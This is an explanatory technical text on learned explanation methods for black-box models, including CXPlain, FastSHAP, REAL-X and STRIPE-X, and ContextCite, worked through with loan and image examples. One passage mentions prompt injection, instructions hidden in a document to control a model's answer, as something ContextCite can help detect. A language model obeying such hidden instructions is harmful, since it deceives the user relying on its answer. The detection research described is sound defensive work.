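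*ReasonX* (2026) can also explain a black box through a local tree, but it generates the neighbours at random, which is simpler than a genetic search. If an instance is far from the decision boundary, every random neighbour may get the same decision. The tree then has a single leaf and perfect fidelity, even though it provides no counterfactual. LORE prevents this by also searching for neighbours that get a different decision. However, ReasonX still uses the black box after fitting the tree, to compute the fidelity of the contrastive rules (its term for counterfactual rules) separately. A user can therefore see how far to trust those rules even when the tree as a whole fits well.

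## How does CXPlain learn what removing an input would do, and in what sense is that causal?

Anchors and LORE run a new search for every prediction they explain, whereas CXPlain does most of its computation in advance. Patrick Schwab and Walter Karlen introduced the method in *CXPlain*. It treats explanation as an ordinary supervised learning task, in which the explainer learns to predict from the input alone what effect removing each feature would have.

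### From errors to training targets

Take one training example with features X and a known correct answer y. A loss function measures how far the black box's output is from y. For classification this is usually the cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability that the black box gives to the correct class. CXPlain queries the black box with the full input and records the error, ε(X). It then masks feature i, for example by setting it to zero or to its average in the dataset, queries again and records the new error, ε(X without i). The removal effect is the difference:

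Δᵢ = ε(X without i) − ε(X).

If masking a feature lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.3, the cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 1.20, and the removal effect is about 1.10. Dividing each effect by the sum of all p effects turns them into shares that sum to 1:

ωᵢ = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + … + Δₚ).

These shares are the training target for the example. The explainer receives X but not y, and outputs its own shares âᵢ. Its last layer is a softmax, which makes every share positive and their sum 1. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and output, averaged over the N training examples. For one example it is

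KL = Σᵢ ωᵢ ln(ωᵢ/âᵢ).

If the target puts all the weight on one feature, an explainer that gives that feature a weight of 0.7 has a loss of ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36, and one that gives it 0.97 has a loss of about 0.03. Features with a target of zero add nothing to the sum, but any weight the explainer gives them reduces the weight on the feature that matters.

Schwab and Karlen, with Miladinovic, had already used this objective in a network that both made predictions and estimated the importance of its inputs. That network required a particular architecture. CXPlain works with any black box because a separate model produces the explanations.

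The explainer never receives y, although its targets depend on it. Suppose some training photographs show a gorilla next to a zebra, and half of them are labeled "gorilla" and half "zebra". Masking the gorilla increases the error only in the first half, so the targets put the weight on the gorilla for those photographs and on the zebra for the rest. Without y, the explainer cannot distinguish the two groups, so its average loss is lowest when it outputs the average target, with half the weight on each animal. A user who asks why the black box predicted "zebra" then gets a map that also highlights the gorilla. This problem hardly matters when the input leaves little doubt about the correct answer, as with the images in the paper's main experiments.

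### Preparing the targets

Each training example takes one query with the full input and one query for each of its p features, with that feature masked, so N examples take N(p + 1) queries. For 10,000 past loan applicants with four features, that is 50,000 queries.

Images have far more features. Masking every pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph separately would take 50,177 queries, and removing a single pixel rarely changes the output much. Schwab and Karlen therefore mask blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, which leaves 196 features and 197 queries per photograph. For handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, they use blocks of 2 × 2, which also gives 196 features. In both cases the map has a resolution of only 14 × 14.

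An explainer for images turns a picture into a map of scores. Schwab and Karlen compare this with segmentation, where a network labels each pixel with the object it belongs to, so they use a U-net, an architecture developed for segmentation. Its first half shrinks the image, combining information from larger and larger areas, and its second half expands the result to the size of the map. Schwab and Karlen also tried a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. It has to learn from the data which pixels are neighbours, and it was significantly less accurate than the U-net on the digits.

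### Features that cover for each other

The loan example shows what removing one feature at a time can miss. Let the loss be 0 if the lender's decision is correct and 1 if it is wrong, and remove a feature by setting it to 0. (Schwab and Karlen recommend zeros only where zero has no special meaning. To keep the example simple, zero here means "no job" or "no savings".) Suppose all the applicants would repay, so approval is correct.

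| Lender's rule | Applicant | Effect of removing J | S | D | L | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J and (S or D) | has all four features | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | J 1, others 0 |
| J and (S or D) | has all but D (is in debt) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | J 1/2, S 1/2 |
| J or (S and D) | has all four features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| S or D | has all four features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

In the first row, the job gets all the weight. Savings and freedom from debt get none, because CXPlain removes one input at a time, and removing either of these makes no difference while the applicant still has the other. They score the same as residence, which the lender ignores, although their Shapley scores were higher. An applicant who concluded that her savings didn't matter could spend them, take on debt and have her next application refused. The applicant in the second row is already in debt, so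 removing the savings does make a difference, and they receive half the weight.

With this loss, and when the original decision is correct, an effect of 1 means that the feature is necessary, in that removing it while keeping everything else the same changes the decision. The job in the first row is necessary but not sufficient, which is why an anchor adds a second condition to it. In the third row, the job is sufficient but not necessary, because having savings and no debt would also have led to approval. All four removal effects are therefore zero, and the formula for the shares divides zero by zero. The same happens with a lender who approves anyone with savings or no debt.

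The paper has no rule for this case, and the *CXPlain* README doesn't mention one. A programmer could add a tiny constant to every effect, but then all four features would get 1/4, including residence. Leaving such examples out of the training data wouldn't solve the problem, because the softmax layer would still produce shares that sum to 1 for inputs where no single removal makes a difference.

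A removal effect is negative when the black box predicts more accurately without the feature. Suppose the applicant in the first row would default. Approving her is then a mistake, and removing the job corrects it, so the effect of J is −1. The sum of the effects is also −1, so J again gets a share of 1. The score is the same whether the job led the lender to the right decision or the wrong one.

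Effects with mixed signs cause a worse problem. Dividing effects of 0.5 and −0.4 by their sum gives shares of 5 and −4, for which the KL divergence is undefined. An implementation must change such effects before training, and how it does so affects what the map means. Setting negative effects to zero hides the features that misled the black box. Taking absolute values keeps those features but makes them indistinguishable from helpful ones. The paper's formula includes neither step, and the README doesn't describe one.

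Most real classifiers output probabilities, so effects of exactly zero are less common than in the loan example. But converting effects into shares discards their size. Effects of 0.001 and 0.003 become 1/4 and 3/4, and so do effects of 1 and 3. A reader of the map therefore can't tell whether a prediction depends heavily on two features or barely changes when any one feature is removed.

### An interval for every score

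To show how uncertain the scores are, Schwab and Karlen train M explainers, each on a bootstrap sample of N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original training set. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the original examples. A feature's score is the median of the M outputs, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. All the explainers can share the same targets, so the black box needs no extra queries, but training takes M times as long.

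A wide interval means that the explainers' scores differ widely, for instance because the training set contains few similar inputs. The interval does not reflect errors that all the explainers share. For the loan applicant with all four features, every explainer is trained on targets that give savings a share of zero, so their scores for savings would all be near zero and the interval would be narrow. The interval measures uncertainty about the size of the removal effect, so a narrow one is no evidence that removal effects are the right thing to measure.

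### Tests on digits and animals

For their main experiments, Schwab and Karlen trained one classifier to distinguish 8s from 3s in MNIST (99.85% accuracy) and another to distinguish gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs (96.73%). Each explanation method ranked the regions of 100 test images per task by importance. Schwab and Karlen then masked the top 10% of each digit or the top 30% of each photograph and measured how far the classifier's confidence p fell in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A fall from 0.99 to 0.5, for example, counts as 4.6. Masking more important regions should cause a larger fall. A person can also check the digit results by eye, because an 8 should look more like a 3 once the strokes that distinguish it are masked.

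On the digits, CXPlain with a U-net did about as well as the best competitor, DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks. On the photographs, it beat the best competitor, LIME (p < 0.01). Plain gradients and integrated gradients did relatively poorly on both tasks. The results are good, but two classifiers with two classes each are a narrow basis for the paper's general claim that CXPlain is more accurate than other methods that work with any black box.

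Schwab and Karlen took the absolute value of every score to put all the methods on the same scale, which probably favoured CXPlain. LIME and SHAP give negative scores to regions that count against the prediction, and masking such a region raises the model's confidence. If a strongly negative region ended up among the top 10% or 30%, it reduced the measured fall in confidence. CXPlain's scores are all positive, so taking absolute values didn't change its ranking.

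Schwab and Karlen also found that CXPlain's maps looked more focused. In one photograph of a gorilla, LIME and SHAP gave considerable weight to the wall behind it, while CXPlain highlighted mainly the gorilla, along with a window frame. They suggest this is because the training objective strongly penalises scores outside the important regions. They may be right, but a map that looks sensible isn't necessarily faithful, and the classifier may have used the wall. An explainer trained on many pictures of gorillas could also learn where the gorilla usually matters and miss what was unusual about this picture.

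CXPlain was significantly faster than LIME and SHAP on both tasks (p < 0.001), by orders of magnitude according to the paper, and about as fast as the gradient methods. LIME and SHAP each used 10,000 perturbed samples per image, whereas a trained explainer needs no queries. These timings exclude computing the targets and then training the U-net, which took 499 seconds for the digits and 372 seconds for the photographs. MNIST has about 12,000 training images of the two digits, so computing their targets required roughly 2.4 million queries, as many as LIME would make for 240 images. CXPlain would therefore soon save computation overall for a company that explains thousands of predictions a day, but not for a researcher who wants to examine 50.

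A smaller experiment shows that CXPlain also runs on text and on a black box without gradients, in this case a random forest of 64 trees that classified short messages as positive or negative with 76% accuracy. CXPlain removed each word by deleting it. Schwab and Karlen report that words with positive or negative connotations got high scores, but they judged this only by reading examples.

### Do wide intervals signal wrong scores?

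Schwab and Karlen tested the intervals on the digits. They ranked the regions of each image by the true change in log odds and again by the explainer's scores, and defined a region's rank error as the difference between its two positions. If the intervals are informative, regions with larger rank errors should have wider intervals. They calculated the correlation between rank error and interval width on 100 unseen images, using the top 2.5% of regions by true change. With five explainers, the correlation was significantly higher than for randomly chosen intervals, and with 100 explainers it was significantly higher still (p < 0.001 for both).

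This is reasonable evidence that a wide interval is a warning sign. The paper calls the correlation strong, but a small p-value shows only that the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of regions is also small. If the regions are the 196 blocks, 2.5% of them is about five per image, and a correlation computed from five points varies a lot. Training the larger ensemble of 100 perceptrons one after another would take about eight hours, since one perceptron of the kind used in this test took 289 seconds.

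A correlation also can't show whether the intervals have the right width. A 90% interval should contain the true share about 90% of the time. Schwab and Karlen chose ranks because true scores are usually unavailable, but the MNIST test images have labels, so the formula gives their true shares. A NeurIPS reviewer of *CXPlain* asked why they hadn't compared the intervals with these values. The published version still relies on ranks, so users have no grounds for assuming that a 90% interval is that reliable.

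### Granger's idea of a cause

The "causal" in CXPlain comes from the economist Clive Granger's 1969 definition, under which x causes y if we can predict y better from all available information than from all of it except x. Economists apply the definition to time series, asking, for example, whether past interest rates improve a forecast of unemployment that already uses every other relevant series.

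The definition assumes that the available information includes every relevant variable and that x comes before y. Observations alone can't establish these assumptions in general. For example, an unrecorded variable may influence both interest rates and unemployment. Schwab and Karlen argue that a black box is a special case in which both assumptions are certain to hold, because its inputs always precede its output and, on deterministic hardware and software, nothing else affects the output.

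The argument works for the output, but CXPlain measures the error, which also depends on the correct answer. Whether an applicant repays a loan may depend on an illness or a divorce that the lender has no record of, so the inputs do not include every variable relevant to the correct answer. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) combines output and error when it describes the score as a feature's causal contribution to the output, measured as a decrease in error. A feature can change the output without changing the error, and CXPlain then assigns it no importance.

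CXPlain also departs from Granger by keeping the black box fixed. Suppose the lender's table had another column that always equals J, and the lender ignored that column. A new predictor of repayment built without J could use the copy and predict just as well, so J would not count as a cause in Granger's sense. Masking J in the existing model would still turn approval into refusal, so CXPlain would give J all the weight. CXPlain's result is more useful to someone who wants to understand this lender, but it describes how the lender uses J, not what information J adds.

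Many researchers use "causal" in another sense, from structural causal models. In such a model, an equation determines each variable from its direct causes. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations in place, so the change carries over to every variable that depends on that one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job (J), or who has savings (S) and no debt, and people who lose their job always use up their savings. When CXPlain sets J to 0 for the applicant with all four features, S stays at 1 and the lender still approves. An intervention that set J to 0 would also bring S down to 0, and the lender would refuse.

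*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats a neural network as a structural causal model and computes the causal effect of each feature on the network's output. This requires assumptions about the causal structure of the input data. CXPlain avoids these assumptions by leaving all the other features unchanged.

Masking is also an intervention, but on the program's input rather than the applicant's life. CXPlain replaces one number in the table and records the black box's output. It tries only one replacement value, so it doesn't show how the output would respond to others, such as a slightly higher income. Schwab and Karlen told the reviewers that they were not trying to estimate the effect of changing a feature's value. After their reply, one reviewer raised the paper's score from 4 to 5 but still worried that most readers would think *CXPlain* was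 about exactly that. Another was disappointed to discover only deep in the paper that it did not use structural models, and wanted the connection to Granger stated as early as possible.

The published paper states that the scores are causal only in that they measure how much each feature improved the black box's accuracy, and that they do not indicate causal relationships in the real world. A high score for the job column means that the lender's decision would have been worse without that column, but it is not evidence that finding a job would make an applicant more likely to repay.

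### Why not compute the effects directly?

The meta-review of *CXPlain*, which summarises the reviewers' judgement, calls the paper solid and the authors' reply compelling. Some of the objections still have only partial answers.

Two reviewers asked why anyone should train a model to predict quantities that a simple formula already gives. Schwab and Karlen agree that the explainer is unnecessary when the correct answers are known, as they are during development, but it is meant for new inputs, whose correct answers usually aren't known. For example, a lender can't know yet whether today's applicant will repay, so it can't calculate how removing an input would change the model's error.

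But it can calculate how removing an input changes the output, which requires no correct answer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes such leave-one-out scores as a common baseline that takes one query per feature. An image with 196 blocks therefore needs 197 queries, including one for the full image. That is about a fiftieth of the number that LIME used in the experiments. An explainer trained on N examples uses fewer queries than this baseline only after it has explained more than N new inputs, because preparing its training data took p + 1 queries per example. The explainer therefore makes most sense if users need many explanations, or need them faster than the black box can answer a few hundred queries.

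CXPlain makes less sense for investigating failures. One reviewer expected explanations to be most useful for outliers and mistakes, but noted that the explainer may not match the black box in these cases. Such cases are rare in the training data, so the explainer has few examples to learn from. Wide intervals might alert the user, but the tests used images from the same datasets as the training images, so there is no evidence yet on how the intervals behave for unusual inputs. If the lender changes its model, the explainer will keep explaining the old one until someone retrains it.

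### Mistakes that stay mistakes

The same reviewer noticed that CXPlain ignores features that only change which mistake the black box makes. Suppose a classifier is given a picture of a gorilla and assigns probabilities of 0.1 to "gorilla", 0.8 to "zebra" and 0.1 to "horse". Masking one region swaps the probabilities of "zebra" and "horse", so the prediction changes from "zebra" to "horse". The cross-entropy is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 in both cases, since it depends only on the probability of the correct class. The region's removal effect is therefore zero, although anyone debugging the classifier would want to know that the region changed the prediction. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because they used classifiers with two classes, where only one wrong prediction is possible.

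A fairly simple remedy is to use the black box's own predictions as labels instead of the correct answers, which the code allows because the user supplies the labels. In the example, the label would be "zebra", and masking the region would raise the cross-entropy from 0.22 to 2.3. The scores would then measure support for the prediction, as an explanation of a prediction should, and the user would not need labelled data. But the scores would no longer measure a gain in accuracy, and the paper's link to Granger depends on that.

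### One feature at a time

A third reviewer criticized masking features one by one as essentially equivalent to assuming that their contributions are additive. That slightly overstates the problem, because the effect of removing a single feature is well defined for any model. Readers make the assumption when they add up the scores of several features, or take a score of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant, as the applicant with savings might. The reviewer accepted that single removals save computation but wanted the paper to admit that they are an extreme approximation. Testing every combination would take too many queries, so later methods sample combinations. Grouping pixels into blocks helps only if the features that can substitute for each other lie in the same block. If either of a zebra's two striped flanks is enough for the prediction, removing one small block from one of them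 will have little effect.

The reviewer also questioned replacing a masked feature with zero or an average, since the output may depend heavily on the replacement. The published paper mentions that drawing replacements from the feature's distribution might be more principled, but the README still recommends zeros as the usual default for tables and images.

### A test close to the training objective

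The same reviewer suspected that the main experiment favoured CXPlain because the experiment's performance measure resembled what the explainer had learned to predict. The suspicion is reasonable, because with two classes and a correct prediction, both the cross-entropy and the fall in log odds depend only on how far the probability of the correct class drops. When blocks are masked one at a time, the two measures rank them in the same order. CXPlain therefore trains on the quantity that the test measures, unlike LIME and SHAP.

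The test doesn't perfectly match what CXPlain is trained to predict. It masks about 20 blocks of a digit or 59 blocks of a photograph together, and the blocks with the largest individual effects aren't always the ones with the largest joint effect. Schwab and Karlen also didn't devise the test to suit their own method, since they took the design from earlier work by Shrikumar and colleagues. The test still favors CXPlain, however, so a ranking by this one test is weak evidence that CXPlain's maps are more faithful in general.

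Another problem with masking as a test is that the altered inputs no longer resemble the model's training data. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues describe this as a major concern with evaluations of this kind. A photograph with 30% of its area masked is unlike anything in ImageNet, so the model's confidence may fall partly because the picture is strange, and not only because the gorilla is gone.

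The comparison doesn't include a method that ranks the blocks of each test image by their directly computed removal effects. Such a method would have been useful for separating how well single removals identify the important regions from how much accuracy is lost when a network estimates those effects.

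## How do later methods learn the effect of removing several inputs together?

CXPlain gave the loan applicant's savings a score of zero, although removing both her savings and her debt-free status would have led to a refusal. An explainer can learn this joint effect only from examples in which several inputs are missing at once. Four features have 16 possible combinations, but the 196 blocks of a photograph have about 10⁵⁹, so every practical method works from a small sample of them.

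### Shapley values in a single pass

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to output approximate Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added. At each training step, the program picks an input x, a class y and a random subset s of the features. It masks the other features and records v(s), the output for class y. It then adds up the network's scores for the features in s and compares the sum with the actual change in output. The loss is the average squared difference:

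L(θ) = E[(v(s) − v(∅) − Σ_{i in s} φᵢ(x, y; θ))²].

Here φᵢ is the network's score for feature i, θ is the network's weights, and v(∅) is the output with everything masked. With d features, the program draws a particular subset of size k with probability proportional to (d − 1)/(C(d, k)·k·(d − k)), where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. Very small and very large subsets therefore come up more often than medium-sized ones. The scores must also add up to the change in output from everything masked to nothing masked. One way to ensure this is to divide any shortfall equally among the features.

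The lender who requires a job (J) and either savings (S) or no debt (D) shows why this loss leads to Shapley values. Leaving out residence, there are six subsets with one or two features, and the formula makes them equally likely. S and D play the same role, so both get a score b, which leaves 1 − 2b for J. The six squared errors add up to 1 − 4b + 12b². CXPlain's scores have b = 0 and a total error of 1, all from the subset with only the job, where the scores predict approval but the lender refuses. The total is lowest at b = 1/6, which gives the Shapley scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The total error is still 2/3 there, because no set of additive scores can reproduce the lender's rule.

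Jethani and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a flexible enough network, the explainer with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values. The proof doesn't show how close a trained network comes, so they measured this on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. On three of them, KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's weighted regression, needed 1,200 to 2,000 queries per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. The most efficient sampling method they tried needed 200 to 500.

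FastSHAP also avoids two of CXPlain's difficulties. It explains the black box's output instead of its error, so it can be trained without the correct answers. And it produces separate scores for each class, so a photograph of a gorilla next to a zebra gets one map for "gorilla" and another for "zebra".

Jethani and colleagues compared the two methods on images, using the same network architecture for both explainers. In the exclusion test, they removed the most important regions first and measured how quickly the predictions stopped agreeing with the original ones. In the inclusion test, they started with no regions and added the most important first. They reported the area under each resulting curve.

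| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 inclusion (higher is better) | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion | Minutes to explain 1,000 Imagenette images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP with FastSHAP's masking | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

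FastSHAP did better than CXPlain on all four measures, though the test probably favoured it. FastSHAP gets v(s) from a second network, trained to predict the black box's output from partly masked images, and the test used a network trained in almost the same way. This similarity can't explain the whole difference, because FastSHAP also beat KernelSHAP on exclusion when KernelSHAP used the same second network. KernelSHAP was better on inclusion but took thousands of times as long. FastSHAP, which learns about joint removals, took 146 minutes to train on Imagenette, compared with 93 for CXPlain.

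### Training on noisy targets

CXPlain computes targets first and then fits a network to them, an approach that would in principle work for Shapley values too. Jethani and colleagues rejected it because accurate Shapley values for a whole training set would require too much computation. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic Amortization* that a network can learn from very inaccurate targets as long as they are right on average.

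Suppose the program adds the loan applicant's features in one random order and records how much each changes the decision. This takes only five queries. Savings change the decision in one order out of six, so the target for savings is 1 with probability 1/6 and 0 otherwise. Neither target equals the true value of 1/6, but a network trained on many similar applicants has the lowest squared error when it predicts the average target, 1/6. The remaining error of 5/36 comes entirely from noise in the targets.

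If the noisy targets are unbiased, the expected training loss equals the loss against the true values plus a constant for the noise, so minimising one minimises the other. More noise only slows training, which Covert and colleagues prove for linear models. Bias is worse because the network learns the wrong function however much data it has. CXPlain's targets are biased if one reads them as estimates of Shapley values, so more training examples would not move the score for savings from zero towards 1/6.

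Covert and colleagues tested the idea on photographs divided into 196 patches. They computed rough Shapley values with KernelSHAP, trained a vision transformer on them, and compared both with values computed from a million samples per image. The network's predictions were much more accurate than its training targets, even when each target came from only 512 samples. The predictions were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. The network also did well on new images. When the targets came from a biased estimator, the results were poor, as the theory predicts.

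The network had a lower error than running KernelSHAP separately for each image with the same total computation, including training. This held for datasets from 250 to 10,000 images, so a learned explainer can be worth training for fairly small collections if the alternative is KernelSHAP. Its accuracy was similar to FastSHAP's, so choosing between the two is mostly a matter of convenience. Covert and colleagues had more trouble with LIME scores, whose scale varies from one image to the next. They also caution that very noisy targets can make the approach ineffective, and that it is hard to predict how many queries a given accuracy will require.

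### When the choice of features gives away the answer

Some learned explainers return a short list of features instead of a score for each. One way to train them uses two networks. A selector takes the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor predicts the label from those features alone. Training rewards both networks for correct predictions and penalises long lists. The selected features may still not be sufficient to determine the label, because the selector can encode the label in which features it picks, and the predictor can learn to decode it.

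Suppose the selector shows the predictor an applicant's residence whenever the lender would approve the loan, and the applicant's debt status whenever the lender would refuse it. The predictor soon learns to predict approval whenever it is shown a residence, whatever the residence is, because the choice of feature alone reveals the decision. It is right every time with a single feature, but a user would conclude that residence decided the loan, although the lender ignores residence.

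In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) describe how, when one network selects features and another predicts the label from them, the selection itself can encode the prediction. They prove that if the features determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best strategy for the two networks is to select at most one feature. On handwritten digits, the method L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while showing its predictor only one pixel.

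To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate network, EVAL-X, to predict the label from randomly chosen features. EVAL-X can't learn a code, because the random choices carry no information about the label. Given the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X was right only 11.4% of the time, close to chance for ten digits. Their method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random subsets, and uses the selector's choices only to train the selector. REAL-X's accuracy on the digits was 93.8%, and EVAL-X reached 86.7% with the features REAL-X selected.

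They also found that these paired networks tend to omit features that determine which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin (a sign of heart injury) makes a heart scan informative, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant image, then pass only that image to the predictor, so the user never learns why the image mattered. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, REAL-X always selected it, while the paired methods did so in 24% to 62% of cases.

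Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both problems. An explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected says more about the label than the values of those features do. In symbols, for selected features v with values a,

P(y | x_v = a, v was selected) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

For coin-toss applicants, knowing that someone has residence leaves the probability of approval at 3/8, but knowing that the selector chose to show residence raises it to 1.

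REAL-X has the same weakness when it can select only a few features. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, where a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X, limited to one patch, picked the relevant animal picture for every image and never the colour. EVAL-X didn't detect this, because an animal picture helps predict the label. They therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for any information in the selection itself from the EVAL-X score. They prove that with a large enough penalty, STRIPE-X ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does, provided the quantities are known exactly.

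This strict ranking has a drawback. An explanation that always shows the bottom right patch doesn't encode, because its choice never varies. STRIPE-X therefore rates it above one that shows the animal picture that determined the label but leaves out the colour, even though many users would prefer the second. Penalising that explanation makes sense for someone who needs to be sure that no hidden feature influenced the selection.

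CXPlain has no predictor that could learn a code, because the black box is fixed before training starts. The program computes the targets by masking features, independently of the explainer. The explainer can reduce its loss only by matching those targets, so moving weight onto residence would increase the loss. FastSHAP is similarly protected because it chooses its subsets at random. However, Jethani and colleagues point out that methods such as CXPlain run the original black box on masked inputs unlike those it was trained on.

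This blocks only one route to encoding. Suppose a user reads a CXPlain target as a list of the features with non-zero scores, and all the applicants would repay. For the first lender, the list shows only the job when an applicant has a job and two other advantages, savings and no debt. An applicant with a job and just one of those advantages gets a list of the job and that advantage. An applicant with a job and neither advantage gets an empty list, because the lender refuses and every removal effect is zero. Every applicant whose list shows only the job is therefore approved, although the lender approves just three quarters of applicants with a job. Because the list depends on savings and debt without showing either, it encodes by Puli and colleagues' definition, even though no network was trained to encode.

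### A new surrogate for every prompt

Removing several inputs together matters more for language models, because long prompts often repeat information and the meaning of one word depends on others. The effect is also harder to measure, since the output is text rather than one of a few classes. The usual solution is to measure how probable the model's original answer remains when parts of the prompt are missing. This requires access to the probability the model assigns to a given text, not just the answer it generates.

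Some methods fit a new surrogate to each prompt, as LIME does. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear surrogate. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) adds terms for interactions between inputs, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits those terms with less computation.

| Method | What it removes | What it predicts | Queries per prompt | Test on new random removals |
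|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | sentences in the supplied documents | log odds of the original answer | 32 to 256 | high rank correlation with the measured effects |
| SPEX | words, sentences or image patches | score for a class, or how probable the original answer remains | about 20,000 for 100 inputs | up to 20% better than methods with one score per input |
| ProxySPEX | words, sentences or image patches | as for SPEX, or a score for how well an image and caption match | about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 inputs | about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear surrogate |

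ContextCite creates at least 32 random versions of the context, keeping or dropping each sentence by a coin toss, and queries the language model with each version. It converts the probability of the original answer into log odds, which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit. It then fits the surrogate by LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and uses the remaining weights as the scores.

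For one question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but LASSO can if only a few sentences matter, and here only two did. The effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate fitted well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks, with two small language models. With 32 queries, it did as well as or better than removing each sentence alone, which takes one query per sentence.

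ContextCite's scores show which sentences led to the answer, whether or not they support it. The scores can therefore help find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to control the model's answer. When such an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source over 95% of the time. The model's own citations would be unlikely to include the injected text, since it usually isn't evidence for anything.

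*AttriBoT* (2024) instead reduces the computation needed for single removals. Among other shortcuts, it replaces the language model under study with a smaller one, and it reports that smaller stand-ins give less faithful scores. Single removals still miss redundancy, such as two sentences that state the same fact. ContextCite's random removals sometimes drop both sentences, so it can give each one part of the credit, but its weights can't show that either one alone would have been enough.

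### Terms for groups of words

That information requires an interaction term. Among applicants with a job, the first lender approves anyone with savings or no debt. Let s be +1 if savings are present and −1 if they have been removed, and let d be the same for freedom from debt. The decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, is then exactly

3/4 + s/4 + d/4 − sd/4.

The last term is negative because the two features can replace each other, so together they add less than the sum of their separate contributions. A linear surrogate omits this term and explains two thirds of the variance in the lender's decisions over the four combinations (R² = 2/3). The interaction accounts for the rest.

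The same example shows that Shapley scores can predict the effect of removals poorly. Savings and no debt each score 1/2, and adding the scores of whichever features remain gives an R² of only 1/3. Shapley scores must add up to the full change in output between having no features and having all of them, which can make them less accurate when about half the features are missing. Butler and colleagues used a sparse linear model as their baseline instead of SHAP because the SPEX experiments had found R² values below zero for SHAP, which is worse than always predicting the average. FastSHAP could therefore estimate Shapley values perfectly and still predict random removals badly.

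SPEX writes the output as a sum of terms like those above, one for each group of inputs that matters. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where the praise depends on the double negative. Methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX finds a term for the pair. Estimating a term for every group is infeasible, since 100 words form about 75 million groups of five alone.

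SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and uses an error-correcting code to choose its masks. Changing the masks in a planned way flips the sign of some terms but not others, and the pattern of flips identifies the words in each large term. SPEX can therefore find the important groups of words without testing every group, but it needs 20,000 queries per prompt, which is still far too many for a large language model.

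ProxySPEX reduces the number of model queries by about a factor of ten at equal accuracy. It relies on the observation that large interaction terms tend to be nested. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when a group of inputs had one of the largest terms, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member did too. Boosted decision trees are good at finding these nested terms because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore queries the model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs, and converts the trees into a sum of interaction terms. It uses 2 to 8 times n log₂ n queries for n inputs.

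Butler and colleagues measured R² on 1,000 new masks for each input. With more queries, the sparse linear surrogate eventually stopped improving while ProxySPEX kept getting better, which is good evidence that the interactions are real. However, the nesting may not hold for every model. If the output is "yes" when exactly one of two words is present, the pair has a large term but neither word has one of its own. The greedy search in Anchors also fails in this kind of case.

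The fitted sums are also too long to read in full. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of all the terms in the trees, but a user trying to understand one answer would see only the largest few. The R² of the whole sum doesn't measure how well those few predict the model's output. ContextCite is a sensible first choice for finding the relevant sentences in a long document. ProxySPEX needs a thousand or more extra queries, but is worth using to learn how particular words or passages combine.

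### Explainers trained once for a language model

Fitting a separate surrogate to each prompt requires new removals every time. The alternative is to learn from removals on many prompts and then explain new ones without further removals, as CXPlain and FastSHAP do for images. Such a method can use the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier part of the text contributes when the model produces the next token (a word or part of a word). Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored each sentence by the average attention it received. This worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so raw attention is unreliable.

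*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead uses removals to learn how attention relates to the effect of each part of the prompt. It reports results competitive with the per-prompt regression, whose design follows ContextCite. The learned scores cover only the effects of individual parts, so they miss interactions, as a linear surrogate does. The method also needs access to the model's attention weights, so it cannot be used on a strict black box.

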